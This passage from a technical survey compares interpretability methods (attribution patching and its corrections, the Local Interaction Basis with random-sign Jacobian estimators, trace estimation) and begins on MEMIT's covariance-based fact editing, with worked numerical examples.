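Even without saturation or cancellation, the estimates can be inaccurate because a response can curve. In an early comparison, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*) applied the method to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input. On a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted line had a slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that attribution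 patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

Scatter alone can produce a slope like that. The slope of a regression line is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads, and an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52. The exact and estimated effects must therefore have had nearly the same spread, which doesn't fit a uniform twofold exaggeration. But the estimates for the largest outliers were too large. When Syed and colleagues moved such an edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean value overestimated the total change.

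They also point out that the method fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean output. KL divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at its minimum of zero on the clean run. Its gradient there is also zero, so every component gets a score of zero.

### AtP\* and integrated gradients

AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' method, corrects saturation and cancellation separately. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, it would multiply the true change of −0.88 by the gradient with respect to the attention weight. Doing this naively for all $T$ keys in a prompt takes on the order of $T^3$ operations, because each key affects the weights at every later position. But changing one key rescales all the other weights at a position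 by the same factor, and using this fact reduces the work to $T^2$. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by running the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the cancellation example has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The sum divided by 11 is 0.10. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, but it is large enough that the component no longer looks negligible.

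GradDrop takes 12 extra backward passes for a 12-layer model, or about half that if the implementation reuses intermediate results. On Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that the plain method had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect paths.

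Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank all the components, then patch them exactly, starting with the highest-ranked. One run is enough to expose an overrated component, but an underrated one may never be patched. They therefore score each method by the total number of forward passes needed to find and check the components with the largest true effects. On Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, and AtP\* did better still. When they averaged over many prompts, GradDrop helped less, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. For neurons in that setting, they recommend plain attribution patching.

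Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deal with curved responses by averaging the gradient along the path from the clean activation to the patched one:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \delta\cdot\nabla L(a+t\delta)\,dt$$

This is exact when only one component moves, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average the slope at a few points. In the attention example, using scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimated change of −0.89, close to the true −0.88.

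But when integrated gradients are applied to one component at a time, they take more compute than the exact patching they approximate. Each point on the integration path needs a forward and a backward pass, while exact patching needs only one forward pass per component. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten points per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days for one task.

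The method saves compute only if all the components move together, so that each point takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole model. Sun uses this version with five points, a number Hanna and colleagues had found to work well. But it measures something different from moving each component separately, because each component's gradient also depends on how far all the others have moved.

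### Patching random subsets and groups

Kramár and colleagues also tested methods that use no gradients. One patches a random subset of components in each run, including each component with probability $p$. A component's estimated effect is the average effect of the runs that patched it minus the average effect of the runs that didn't. As with KernelSHAP's random subsets of words, every run contributes to the estimate for every component.

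If the effects of components add up, this estimate is unbiased. If pairs of components interact, the bias is $p$ times the sum of the component's interactions, because a run that includes the component also includes each possible partner with probability $p$. A small $p$ keeps the bias low but leaves few runs that include any given component. With $p = 0.01$ and 10,000 runs, each component appears in about 100. If the effect of a run has a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error is about 0.05.

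Another method patches fixed groups of components, then tests each member of the groups with the largest effects. The 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small would form 192 groups of 192. Testing every group and then every neuron in the top five groups would take 192 + 960 = 1,152 runs. The method can miss two large effects of opposite sign if they are in the same group, because they can cancel. A hierarchical version combines the groups into larger ones, tests those first, and then tests the smaller groups within those that have the largest effects.

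These methods took more forward passes than attribution patching to find the top components. But patching random subsets can also bound the size of the effects that the filter missed, which a gradient can't do. Kramár and colleagues set aside the components with the highest AtP\* scores and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they use a t-test on the difference between the two averages to test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least some threshold $\theta$. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ at which they can reject this hypothesis for every remaining component.

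Suppose the measured difference for one component is 0.02, with the standard error of 0.05 from above. At 99% confidence, its true effect is below about 0.14. But among 36,000 components, a few measured differences will be four standard errors from zero by chance, which pushes the bound for the whole set above 0.3. More runs lower this bound. In one of the AtP\* paper's tests, which set aside the top 1,024 components, the bound converged fairly early to the largest effect that AtP\* had missed. The bound covers sampling error but not the structural error from interactions, which the t-test assumes is small.

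### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. The error of attribution patching is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $L$ with respect to the component's activation. A Hessian-vector product gives $H\delta$ without building $H$.

This Hessian depends on everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it ($r = 0.04$). Corrections based only on this local curvature need almost no extra computation, but they produced errors above 750%.

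They divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and correct only the components where this ratio exceeds a threshold. They tried a threshold of 0.3 on three open models. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 7.0% of the components, and correcting those reduced the median error by 10.1%. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it flagged 14.9% and the error fell by 23.9%, and on Gemma-2-2B, it flagged 19.0% and the error fell by 30.1%. The median moves little when most components are left uncorrected. In separate runs on the same models, correcting every attention head reduced the median error by 72% to 90%. The flags are also imprecise. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

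A more basic problem with this workflow is that the diagnostic contains the same second-order term as the correction, so computing it for every component already gives the correction for every component. Flagging can save compute only if the flagged components then get a more compute-intensive treatment.

Zhang and Wang's method splits $\delta$ into $K$ equal steps and makes a second-order estimate at each, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. The attention example shows why this can be necessary. At a score of 8, the second-order term is −0.017, five times the first-order estimate, so the diagnostic gives a clear warning. But adding the term only changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.020, still far from −0.88. Five steps give −0.95.

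The table below has the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
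| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

On Pythia-410M, the single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The Gemma result is puzzling because ten-point integrated gradients also left an error of about 41%, although the integral they approximate is exact. Either ten points are far too few for these prompts, or something else in the comparison is wrong.

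In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimates the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, ranking it 27th of 144 when its exact effect ranks 7th. Earlier work had identified this head as part of the mechanism for the indirect-object task because it detects repeated names. The one-step correction raises its rank to 12th.

A much simpler remedy for neurons is to patch their values after the activation function. When Zhang and Wang patched before it on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35%, and the correction reduced it to 12%. When they patched after it, the error was only 4% even without the correction, because the estimate no longer had to account for the activation function's curvature. Kramár and colleagues had patched neurons at that point for the same reason.

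Second-order corrections save compute only if components can share a Hessian-vector product. Zhang and Wang propose computing a single product with the changes to all components at once and reading off each component's correction. But each component's entry in that product also contains its interactions with all the others. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, these combined interaction terms were typically 77 times the size of a head's own second-order term. Isolating a head's own term takes a separate product, which requires a forward pass and two backward passes, while measuring the head's exact effect takes only one forward pass.

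### A few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues therefore use the extra compute to patch some components exactly, then use those measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. This works because the errors follow a pattern. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the test error. Errors on the same prompt tended to have the same sign, and a component with a large error on some prompts usually had a similar error on others.

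For a single prompt, GUIDED-AP makes 256 exact measurements per layer. It first measures 64 components drawn evenly from across the ranking of estimates and takes the median of their errors. It uses the rest on the components with the largest estimates, then shifts every unmeasured component's estimate by that median. A mean would be too sensitive to the few very large errors. On Gemma-2-9B with the indirect-object task, shifting by the median reduced the total error by 17% compared with using all 256 measurements on the largest estimates, while shifting by the mean reduced it by only 5%.

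The sample must also be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the total error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. They timed several methods on layers of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B. The results below are for the indirect-object task and give the error as a percentage of the summed size of all true effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
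|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step second-order correction, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points, 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0 | 125 |

The second-order correction was slower and less accurate than patching the neurons with the largest estimates. With five steps, correcting 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 exactly. The timings depend on the implementation, but their ordering agrees with the number of passes each method needs. On another model, a Hessian-vector product took about 15 times as long as an exact measurement, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

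Plain attribution patching was already within 1.5% here, and patching the neurons with the largest estimates found the ten most important neurons about as reliably as GUIDED-AP did. GUIDED-AP's correction is mainly useful for getting accurate effect sizes across the whole layer. On the indirect-object task, GUIDED-AP reached an average error of 1% in 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 16.4. On subject-verb agreement, 32 exact measurements reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, so the correction was unnecessary. On factual completion, the correction missed the target.

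With many prompts for the same task, GUIDED-AP can estimate each component's typical error from a few of them. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, then used them to correct the heads' estimated average effects over 100 new prompts without further measurements. The correction reduced the error by 75% to 79% for factual completion on two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% for the indirect-object task on Qwen2.5-7B. They had measured each head on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there were probably not typical. Where the correction helped, they project that it would save as much computation as its measurements required after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts.

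### Exact patching as the ground truth

All these error figures take exact patching as the truth. But in a patched run, one head has the output it would have for Beijing while everything that doesn't depend on it still has the values for Barcelona, and probably no prompt would produce that combination. The way later layers respond to it may be poor evidence of what they normally do. Kramár and colleagues limit the problem by using only values from real prompts, which rules out setting a component to zero or to its average, but this guarantees only that each value is realistic on its own.

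I think defenders of patching are right that every experiment sets something to a value it would not otherwise have had, and that the measured effect is a true fact about the network that anyone can reproduce. But the effect of patching a component is not the same as the component's role in normal operation.

Patching can understate a component's importance because later components can compensate for the patch, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge. If a second head takes over when the first is patched, the output changes little, even though the model normally relies on the first. An alternative is to measure only a component's direct effect on the output, which takes little compute for all components at once. But this misses every component that works through others, including everything at token positions before the last.

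The results also depend on the contrasting prompt. Patching from the Beijing prompt can reveal components that represent the city, but a component that detects the request for a country has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so its measured effect is near zero. Averaging over prompts can also hide a head that responds to one particular name, because its effect may be large on a few prompts but small on average.

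Syed and colleagues' results suggest that linear scores may not need to match exact patching closely to find circuits (sets of connected components that perform a task). Their scores fit exact patching poorly on individual edges, but recovered circuits better than ACDC, an automated search based on exact patching, on two of three tasks. However, the reference circuits came from human researchers, and Syed and colleagues warn that these are imperfect.

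The benchmarks of Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Zhang and colleagues can't settle the matter, because they compare each approximation with exact patches of the same kind. A researcher can at least test how much a finding depends on the patch by repeating the experiment with several contrasting prompts and in the opposite direction, restoring clean values in a run on the contrasting prompt. With attribution patching, each repetition takes only about as much compute as three forward passes, so a researcher can repeat the ranking many times and save exact patching for the components that stay near the top.

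## The Local Interaction Basis: estimating Jacobian sums with random signs

Attribution patching scores components that have already been chosen, such as attention heads, neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to derive better components from the network's own computation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim et al., 2024) describes new coordinates for each layer's activations, called the LIB. Directions that don't affect the next layer should disappear, and each remaining direction should affect only a few directions in the next layer. Researchers could then draw the network as a graph and look for circuits in it.

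Finding the coordinates of the Local Interaction Basis requires sums over very large Jacobians. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated these sums by multiplying terms by random signs. The coordinates didn't make language models easier to understand, but the estimator is useful well beyond this method.

### Two rotations and a graph

The first step is principal component analysis. The method computes the covariance matrix $G$ of a layer's activations over $N$ sequences of $T$ tokens. The eigenvectors of $G$ are the principal components. The method rotates the activations to line up with them, drops directions with almost no variance, and rescales each remaining direction to a variance of one (whitening).

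The second step looks at how the next layer responds. For a sequence $x$, write $J_{is,jt}(x)$ for the derivative of feature $i$ at position $s$ in the next layer with respect to whitened activation $j$ at position $t$ in this one. The method computes the second-moment matrix of these derivatives:

$$M_{jk} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{x}\sum_{s,t}\sum_{i} J_{is,jt}(x)\,J_{is,kt}(x)$$

The matrix's eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked vertically, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the next layer responds to changes along its eigenvector. The method rotates the whitened activations to align with these eigenvectors, drops directions with eigenvalues near zero, and multiplies each remaining direction by the square root of its eigenvalue. Whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so this second rotation doesn't reintroduce correlations.

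Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances of 9 and 1, and the next layer depends only on the second. Principal component analysis ranks the first higher, but LIB drops it because the next layer's derivatives with respect to it are all zero.

Since $M$ depends on the features chosen for the next layer, the calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. The final step is to draw a graph with an edge between every pair of features in adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients to compute one feature's attribution to the other, and the edge's weight is the root mean square of that attribution over the data.

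### Why transformers make the Jacobian expensive

$G$ and $M$ are the same size, but each sample for $G$ is a vector of activations, while each sample for $M$ is a Jacobian. In a transformer, attention lets one position affect later positions, so the Jacobian has two feature indices and two position indices.

GPT-2 small has a width of 768, and Bushnaq and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens. The Jacobian from one layer to the next therefore has $(768 \times 1{,}024)^2$ entries per sequence, or about $6 \times 10^{11}$. Nearly half are zero, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. Each row's contribution can be added to $M$ as it is computed, so the full matrix doesn't have to be stored. But each row takes its own backward pass through the layer, which means 786,432 passes per sequence.

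The factor of 768 comes from the features in the next layer. The factor of 1,024 comes from the positions, and random signs remove it.

### The random-sign estimator

Fix one sequence, one feature $i$ in the next layer and one source position $t$. Write $a_s$ for the derivative of feature $i$ at position $s$ with respect to activation $j$, and $b_s$ for the derivative with respect to activation $k$. The sum over $s$ in the formula for $M_{jk}$ is then $\sum_s a_s b_s$. It makes no difference to write this as a double sum with an identity matrix, where $\delta_{ss'}$ is 1 if $s = s'$ and 0 otherwise:

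$$\sum_s a_s b_s = \sum_{s,s'} \delta_{ss'}\, a_s b_{s'}$$

Now draw a vector $\phi$ of independent random signs, one for each position. The product $\phi_s\phi_{s'}$ is always 1 if $s = s'$. Otherwise it is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages zero. The average of this product over $R$ random vectors therefore approximates $\delta_{ss'}$, and substituting it into the double sum gives

$$\sum_s a_s b_s \approx \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Bigl(\sum_s \phi_{r,s}\,a_s\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{s'} \phi_{r,s'}\,b_{s'}\Bigr)$$

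The estimate is unbiased for any $R$. It saves compute because differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can compute a signed sum of derivatives. To get $\sum_s \phi_s a_s$, the method multiplies feature $i$ by the random sign at each position, adds up the results, and runs the backward pass from the total. This gives the signed sums for every activation at every source position.

A backward pass from a single position covers up to $T$ source positions, so covering every pair of positions takes on the order of $T^2$ work. Using $R$ signed sums takes on the order of $RT$ work instead. For GPT-2 small with $R = 1$, each layer needs 768 backward passes per sequence instead of 786,432.

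Suppose a sequence has three tokens, and the derivatives of feature $i$ at the three positions are 2, −1 and 3 with respect to activation $j$ at the first token, and 1, 2 and 1 with respect to activation $k$ at the same token. The exact contribution to $M_{jj}$ is 4 + 1 + 9 = 14, and the contribution to $M_{jk}$ is 2 − 2 + 3 = 3. Reversing every sign changes neither estimate, so the eight sign patterns reduce to four cases.

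| Signs | Signed sum for $j$ | Its square | Signed sum for $k$ | Product of the sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| +, +, − | −2 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| +, −, + | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| −, +, + | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 14 | | 3 |

The averages match the exact values, although no single row does. The signs have to be random. If they were always plus, as in the first row, the estimate of $M_{jj}$ would be 16 every time, and more data wouldn't correct it.

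### Trace estimation and lattice physics

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Hutchinson showed in 1989 how to estimate it from products with random vectors:

$$\operatorname{tr}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi^\top K \phi\bigr]$$

The estimator for $M_{jj}$ is a special case in which $K_{ss'} = a_s a_{s'}$, so that the trace is the sum of the squared derivatives. With random signs and a symmetric $K$, the variance of a single draw is

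$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\phi^\top K\phi\bigr] = 2\sum_{s\neq s'} K_{ss'}^2$$

In the three-token example, the variance is 196, so the standard deviation is 14, as large as the answer. Only the off-diagonal entries contribute to the variance, because $\phi_s^2$ is always exactly 1. Random numbers from a normal distribution would also give an unbiased estimate, but their squares vary, which adds $2\sum_s K_{ss}^2$ to the variance. In the example, this would double the variance to 392.

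Physicists had already studied this choice in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates quarks on a grid of points in space and time. Some quantities in these simulations depend on the trace of the inverse of a very large matrix. In *Stochastic Estimation with Z2 Noise* (1994), Dong and Liu compared random signs with normally distributed numbers and two other kinds of noise. For a matrix with 1.18 million rows, they calculated that normal noise would give a standard deviation 1.54 times as large as random signs, and so would need 2.4 times as many vectors for the same accuracy. A later paper, *Finite Density Algorithm in Lattice QCD*, uses entries drawn from $\pm1$ and $\pm i$, for which the error also comes only from off-diagonal terms.

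Inverting the matrix exactly would have meant solving one linear system per row. Dong and Liu used 200 random vectors, about 5,900 times fewer than the number of rows. For the plain trace, one vector gave an error of around 0.12%. The largest entries of the inverse were on and near the diagonal, and the random errors largely cancelled over a million rows. They warn that the method fails for individual entries far from the diagonal, where the true values shrink exponentially but the noise doesn't.

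The matrix in the LIB example is much less favourable, since its off-diagonal entries are about as large as its diagonal ones. For a matrix of this form, the standard deviation of one draw can reach 141% of the trace. The estimate of $M$ is probably more accurate than that, for two reasons. It sums over many features and source positions, so some of the errors cancel. Also, Bushnaq and colleagues treat the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, as part of every layer's input and output. A change at one position therefore often has its largest effect at the same position, and a single large term adds no sign error.

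### More random vectors or more data

Bushnaq and colleagues used one random vector per sequence in all their experiments. Let $\sigma_D^2$ be the variance of the exact quantity between sequences and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance that one random vector adds. With $N$ sequences and $R$ vectors for each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_D^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{R}\right)$$

Increasing $R$ reduces only the second term, but increasing $N$ reduces both because each new sequence comes with its own random vectors. Suppose both variances are 1 and there is enough compute for 1,000 vectors. Using 1,000 sequences with one vector each gives a variance of 0.002, while using 100 sequences with ten vectors each gives 0.011.

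Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that more data is always better than more vectors. This assumes that a new sequence takes little more compute than a new vector, which is true here. A new sequence requires a forward pass through GPT-2 small, roughly as much arithmetic as 36 passes through a single attention layer, while a new vector requires 768 backward passes through that layer. A second vector would pay off only if the signs added more than about 40 times as much variance as the differences between sequences. (The paper's formula for the sign error, as printed, gives the variance for a single vector. The variance of the average is smaller by a further factor of $RN$.)

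In lattice physics, however, the equivalent of a sequence is a gauge configuration, a simulated snapshot of the field that takes a lot of compute to generate. It therefore makes sense to use many random vectors on each one, as Dong and Liu did. *Effective noise reduction techniques for disconnected loops in Lattice QCD* (2009) gives the practical rule that noise from the random vectors shouldn't be the main source of statistical error. Once that noise is smaller than the variation between configurations, extra vectors barely reduce the total error.

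### Random signs over features

The same trick could remove the remaining factor of 768 by giving random signs to the next layer's features as well. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this and found large errors, even with as many random vectors as features, so they kept the exact sum over features.

With that many vectors the trick saves no computation, since the exact sum takes the same number of passes. The errors are still surprisingly large, because according to the variance formula, 768 vectors should add an error of at most about 5% to a diagonal entry of $M$, even for one sequence. The eigenvectors may be more sensitive, because a small error in $M$ can rotate them by a large angle when their eigenvalues are close together.

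A fairer test would use one random vector for positions and features together and put the saved compute into more data. For an attention layer, this would allow about 22 times as many sequences for the same compute. If the exact value of a diagonal entry varied by 30% between sequences, the relative variance of its estimate from $N$ sequences would be $0.09/N$ with the exact sum over features. With random signs and 22 times the data, it could be as high as $(0.09 + 2)/(22N)$, or about $0.095/N$. The extra data would then roughly offset the extra noise, so randomising the features would help little unless sequences differed more than this.

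### Is one vector exact for feed-forward layers?

Bushnaq and colleagues state that a single random vector gives an exact result for the feed-forward (MLP) layers, because those layers process each position separately. This is true for $M$ because the derivative of feature $i$ at position $s$ with respect to an activation at position $t$ is zero unless $s = t$. The signed sum therefore has only one term, $\phi_t a_t$, and the product for activations $j$ and $k$ is $\phi_t^2 a_t b_t = a_t b_t$, whatever the sign.

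For the edges of the graph, the statement doesn't hold for the formula they give. Let $A_s$ be the attribution of an input feature to an output feature at position $s$, after adding up the contributions from all source positions. The squared edge weight is an average of $\sum_s A_s^2$, which the random-sign formula estimates as

$$\Bigl(\sum_s \phi_s A_s\Bigr)^2 = \sum_s A_s^2 + \sum_{s\neq s'}\phi_s\phi_{s'}A_sA_{s'}$$

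In a feed-forward layer, each $A_s$ depends only on the activations at position $s$, but every position still has one, so the cross terms remain. If the attributions at three positions are 2, −1 and 3, the exact sum is 14 again, and the formula gives 0, 4, 16 or 36 depending on the signs.

For 1,024 positions with attributions of similar size, the estimate from one sequence has a standard deviation of about 141% of the true value. Averaging over 500 sequences would reduce that to about 6%, or about 3% for the edge weight, which is the square root of the estimate. This error is tolerable for ranking edges, and in a feed-forward layer it is easy to avoid without extra passes. The backward pass gives a separate gradient for each position, containing only that position's random sign. Multiplying each gradient by the activation and squaring the product removes the sign, so adding up the squares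 over positions gives the exact answer.

### The GPT-2 budget

For GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the principal components from 50,000 sequences, or 51 million tokens. They estimated $M$ from 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens, which took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. Without random signs, they would have had to treat every position separately, which would have multiplied the number of backward passes by 1,024. If the running time grew in proportion, the estimate would have taken nearly three years on one GPU.

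They also applied the method to TinyStories-1M, a language model with a million parameters and a width of 64. This model was small enough for them to use 50,000 sequences, or 10 million tokens, for $M$.

### What the new coordinates revealed

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how sparse the interactions were by removing edges from the graph, smallest first, until the network's performance fell below a threshold. They compared LIB with plain principal component analysis, which is also LIB's first step.

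On small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, LIB needed fewer edges than principal components did, between every pair of layers and for all five random seeds. In one network, keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal components spread this distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this direction to its average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. The intervention uses the true label, so some improvement was expected, but the result shows that the network uses this direction to tell the two categories apart.

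A transformer trained on modular addition gave mixed results. LIB needed fewer edges across the attention layer for all five seeds, but it needed fewer across the feed-forward layer for only three. LIB was better at excluding information that later layers don't use. Over the five seeds, the principal components of the middle layer included 14 apparently irrelevant features, compared with three in LIB.

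On GPT-2 small, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy. LIB's first four directions mainly represented a token's position, which explained about 97% of their variance, and principal component analysis gave much the same ones. Most of the other directions had no clear meaning, and the researchers found no separate modules in the graph.

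### Was the estimator to blame?

Noise from the random signs can't explain all of this, because the signs add no error to $M$ in the feed-forward layers, yet the edges across those layers were also dense and hard to interpret. The small sample of 500 sequences is a more plausible cause. On TinyStories-1M, with 20 times as many tokens and a much smaller matrix to estimate, LIB was consistently sparser than principal components across both attention and feed-forward layers, but its features still weren't interpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because they thought even a similar gain in sparsity would be too small to be useful.

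One could test the estimate more directly by computing $M$ on two separate halves of the data and comparing the resulting directions, because any disagreement would reflect both the sign noise and the differences between sequences.

Gradients might also miss important interactions, as attribution patching does when attention saturates. A reader raised this concern in a comment on Apollo Research's LessWrong summary of the work. Someone replied that evaluating gradients along a path from a baseline had given similar results, and instead blamed the assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. If a model stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few active at a time, no rotation can give each concept its own axis, so the error would come from this assumption rather than from sampling.

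*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* complicates this explanation. It reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement task. Individual neurons can therefore make good features without a larger dictionary. But GPT-2 small has four times as many neurons per layer as residual-stream dimensions, so the neurons are already a larger set of directions than LIB could find in the residual stream. A rotation also mixes neurons, which can remove any sparsity that depends on individual neurons.

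### Averaged Jacobians in later work

More recent methods often average the Jacobian itself instead of its square. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which uses the average derivative of the final layer with respect to an earlier one to show which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Averaging the Jacobian doesn't require random signs. In the three-token example, one backward pass from the unsigned total gives the exact sum of the derivatives, 4. The lens still takes one backward pass per output dimension for each prompt, but each pass covers every earlier layer at once. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, and the lens outperformed two older methods with as few as ten prompts.

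However, strong effects can cancel out in an average. If a direction raises an output by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but its second moment is 9. LIB would keep this direction, while an averaged Jacobian would not show its effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes the related point that an average Jacobian needn't behave like any of the Jacobians it averages.

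*Shaped SAEs* (2026) combines a step much like LIB's second rotation with the larger dictionaries that LIB lacked. It uses the singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian to emphasise the directions that affect later layers, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the reshaped activations.

Random vectors are also useful when even one pass per output dimension is too many. *J-CoT* (2026), which feeds a model's intermediate activations back into it as a form of reasoning, builds Jacobian lenses from randomised low-rank estimates. It applies them to Qwen3-8B-Base, a model of width 4,096, again with 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. A standard version of this technique multiplies the Jacobian by, say, 100 random vectors to find the directions in which its outputs are largest, then runs 100 backward passes to compute the Jacobian in those directions alone. This takes about 200 passes per prompt instead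 of 4,096, but discarding the weaker directions adds a structural error.

Random signs work best for researchers who need only a single number from the Jacobian. *Assessing local deformation and computing scalar curvature with nonlinear conformal regularization* (2025) uses them to estimate the sum of a Jacobian's squared entries, to measure how a decoder network stretches its input space. For generative models that turn noise into data by following a learned flow, the trace of the Jacobian measures how fast the flow spreads out. Computing the trace exactly takes one backward pass per dimension, as *Divergence-Suppressing Couplings for Rectified Flow* (2026) notes, while estimating it takes one per random vector. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses fewer than ten products to help detect unusual inputs.

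*StAD* (2026) reviews two improved trace estimators, Hutch++ and XTrace. Hutch++ uses some of its products to find the directions that contribute most to the trace, computes their share exactly, and estimates only the remainder with random vectors. This helps when the goal is an accurate trace for one particular matrix. LIB averages over many sequences, so the extra products would usually be more useful on new sequences.

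## MEMIT: how many tokens an activation covariance needs

Bushnaq and colleagues ran 51 million tokens through GPT-2 small to find its principal components, although the covariance matrices were only 768 entries wide. They didn't test whether fewer tokens would have been enough. Researchers who edit facts in language models have tested smaller samples, because collecting such a matrix can take longer than making the edits.

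*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which changes thousands of facts in a language model at once by adding a correction to a few weight matrices. After an edit, the model might complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball", but its answers about other facts should stay the same. MEMIT uses the second-moment matrix of the edited layer's inputs to protect those answers.

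### Editing a weight matrix in closed form

MEMIT edits $W_0$, the second weight matrix in a layer's feed-forward part, and treats it as a lookup table. The input vector $k$, called a key, represents a subject such as Michael Jordan, and the output carries information about that subject. For each new fact, gradient descent first finds an output $v_e$ that would make the model state it. MEMIT then chooses the change $\Delta$ to the weights that minimises

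$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_k\|\Delta k\|^2 + \sum_e \|(W_0+\Delta)k_e - v_e\|^2$$

The first term is the average disturbance to the layer's output on ordinary text, for which Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia. The second is the error on the edited facts. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 15,000 for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, determines how much weight the old knowledge gets. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact solution:

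$$\Delta = R K^\top\left(\lambda C + K K^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_k[kk^\top]$$

The columns of $K$ are the edited keys, and the columns of $R$ are the output changes required for those keys. $C$ is the second-moment matrix, and it affects the edit only through the inverse. For GPT-J, the matrix to invert is 16,384 × 16,384, regardless of how many facts are in the batch.

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated inputs with average squares of 100 and 1, and the edited key is (1, 1). With $\lambda = 1$ and a requested change of 1 in a single output, the formula gives weights of about 0.005 and 0.50. The edit therefore relies almost entirely on the second input, which is usually small on other text. Its average squared disturbance is 0.25, compared with 6.4 for an edit that uses both inputs equally to get the same change on the edited key.

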